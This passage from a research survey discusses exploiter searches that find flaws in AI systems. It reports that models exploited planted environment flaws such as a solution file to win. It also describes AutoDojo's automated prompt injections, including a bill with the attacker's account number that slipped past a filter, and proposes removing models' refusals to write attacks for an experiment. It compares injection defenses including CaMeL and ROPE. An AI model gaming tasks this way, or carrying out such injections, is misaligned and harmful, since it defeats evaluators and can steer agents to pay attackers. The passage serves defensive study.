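| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Average of all twelve | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% |

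Roth and colleagues point out that a model's rate of finding one kind of flaw was a poor guide to its rate for another, which makes it hard to estimate the total number of natural flaws. Six finds would suggest a total of about 17 if natural flaws were as easy to find as the planted code bugs, but about 160 if they were as hard as inserting text.

Models also used a flaw less when it was better hidden. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 used the solution file every time when Roth and colleagues told them where it was, but never when they had to look for it, even if it was in their own starting folder.

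These rates depend on both the models' ability to find flaws and their willingness to use them. The researchers asked the models to win and didn't mention that there were flaws to find. Forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't eliminate them. To measure what a search can find, a designer should tell the exploiter to look for flaws. Repeated finds by one agent also shouldn't count as independent, because models that remembered earlier games almost always reused a flaw once they had used it.

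Planted flaws may differ from natural ones in ways that nobody can check. Designers can plant only the flaws they think of, and they may overlook the same kinds of flaws as the people who built the search. Planted flaws also tend to be separate from the rest of the system, whereas KataGo's trouble with rings came from how it had learned to judge every group of stones. Roth and colleagues' method works best in environments with no flaws of their own, so it is hard to test planted and natural flaws side by side.

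Known flaws that arose naturally can be a better test. A designer could restore an early version of a target and see whether a new search finds the weaknesses that people later discovered. Böhme and Falk ran this kind of test on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. Their fuzzer found one vulnerability within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but never found two others in runs of up to six hours. Such tests still favor the search somewhat, because they include only flaws that somebody has managed to find.

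### An experiment to separate the two readings

None of these methods shows whether a more capable exploiter would find more. To test that, researchers could vary capability and search method together against one target:

1. Freeze the target so that every exploiter faces the same weaknesses.
2. Choose four language models of increasing capability, and train away their refusals to write attacks.
3. Have each model use the same three search methods, with the same number of queries to the target. The methods might be reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, and a tree search.
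4. Run each of the 12 combinations 60 times from a fresh start. A class with a 5% chance per run will then turn up at least once about 95% of the time.
5. Have people sort the successful exploits into classes without knowing which exploiter produced them.
6. Use the three weaker models' results to predict what the strongest will find, write the prediction down, and only then run the strongest.

This takes 720 runs, which is feasible when searching for prompts that attack a language model but not for Go, where training one exploiter can take hundreds of chip-days. The table shows made-up results for two of the models and two of the methods. The numbers stand for exploit classes.

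| Exploiter | If the capability reading is right | If the search reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, method A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Weak model, method B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Strong model, method A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Strong model, method B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

If the capability reading is right, the strongest model should find classes that the weaker models missed, and the trend among the weaker models should roughly predict how many. It should also find much the same classes whichever method it uses. If the search reading is right, the strongest model should mostly find the classes that weaker models found with the same method, though it may need fewer runs. The choice of method would then predict which classes are found better than the choice of model would.

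Running the same exploiter more times can't alone distinguish the two readings, because under either one the runs would eventually produce mostly repeats. But with too few runs, a class of exploits that a weak model would have found on its fiftieth attempt could look like one that only a strong model can find.

Real results would probably be mixed. A tree search might add nothing for a weak model and a lot for a strong one, so designers would need a separate forecast for each method. Strong models might also change methods when left alone, as Claude did when it rewrote the instructions for its own team of agents, so it would be worth adding runs in which each model plans its own search. If the strongest model finds new classes only in those runs, capability matters because stronger models search differently.

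Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this experiment in *AutoDojo*. They had a language model write prompt injections and revise them over six rounds based on how often each one worked. Against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and protected by a filter called PIGuard, the attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, 26.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 24.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Increasing the number of rounds from two to twelve raised the success rate from 26.0% to 30.8%. Changing the method sometimes mattered more. Against another filter, DataFilter, AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time, while the best of four earlier methods succeeded 5.7% of the time with the same number of attempts on the target.

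This is weak evidence that exploiter searches reveal only what the search can find. The three models may have been too close in capability to show a difference. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and warn against reading much into small gaps. They also changed only one factor at a time and counted successes instead of exploit classes.

### Guarantees that don't depend on search

A designer can sometimes prove that no exploit of a certain kind exists, as with certified regret in auctions. For image classifiers, a certificate guarantees that no sufficiently small change to an image can change the model's answer. One common way to get such a certificate is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote among the model's answers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of change that the certificate covers:

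r = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. Any change smaller than that leaves the answer the same, whatever method an attacker uses to find it. The vote is a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

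Cullen and colleagues argue that such certificates provide less security than their name suggests. A certificate for small changes to pixels usually doesn't cover rotating the image. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a classifier that gives every image the same answer would always get a certificate, and an image that an attacker has already altered can get one too. Attackers who can see the certificates can skip the changes they rule out. Some methods avoid sampling by tracing the effect of every small change through the network layer by layer, but they need too much time and memory to be practical for complex models.

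A more practical approach for AI agents is to restrict what they can do. If an agent has no tool for sending money, no prompt injection can make it send any. Designers can also control where the details of an action come from. A defense called CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Before each action, CaMeL checks the source of every detail, such as an account number, against a set of rules. ROPE, which shares some designers with AutoDojo, blocks sensitive actions when an important detail comes from untrusted text instead of the user.

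Ma and colleagues compared these designs with filters that look for suspicious text. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. The fixed attack is a standard injection written in advance. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
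| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ROPE (checks sources) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (checks sources) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

In one example, the fixed attack used a bill with a hidden message telling the assistant to send money to the attacker, and PIGuard removed the message. AutoDojo got past PIGuard by writing an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number as the payee. The bill contained nothing that looked like an instruction, so PIGuard let it through and the assistant paid. Rewording doesn't get an attack past a rule about where the account number came from.

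AutoDojo's success rates, like those of any search, are lower bounds. Ma and colleagues also required AutoDojo to produce new attacks, so it couldn't use the fixed attack when that worked better. The argument for CaMeL and ROPE depends on someone having written the right rules, not on these rates. Some attacks still got through ROPE, at a rate of 4.4%, and CaMeL's rate ranged from 0.0% to 1.8% across five models.

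CaMeL also cut the number of tasks the agent completed by more than half compared with no defense. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier test on a different set of tasks in which CaMeL stopped every attack but the agent completed none of the tasks. ROPE kept most of the agent's usefulness but allowed a few more attacks. Restrictions are hardest to write when users let outside text determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. The agent can't carry out that request if it treats the list only as data.

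Proofs and restrictions can also fail where the real system differs from the designer's model of it. Böhme mentions a theft of $31 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2017. Its designers had formally verified that the protocol was sound, but the thief exploited a mistake in the software that implemented it. An exploiter search on the finished software could look for such mistakes, which a proof about the protocol doesn't cover.
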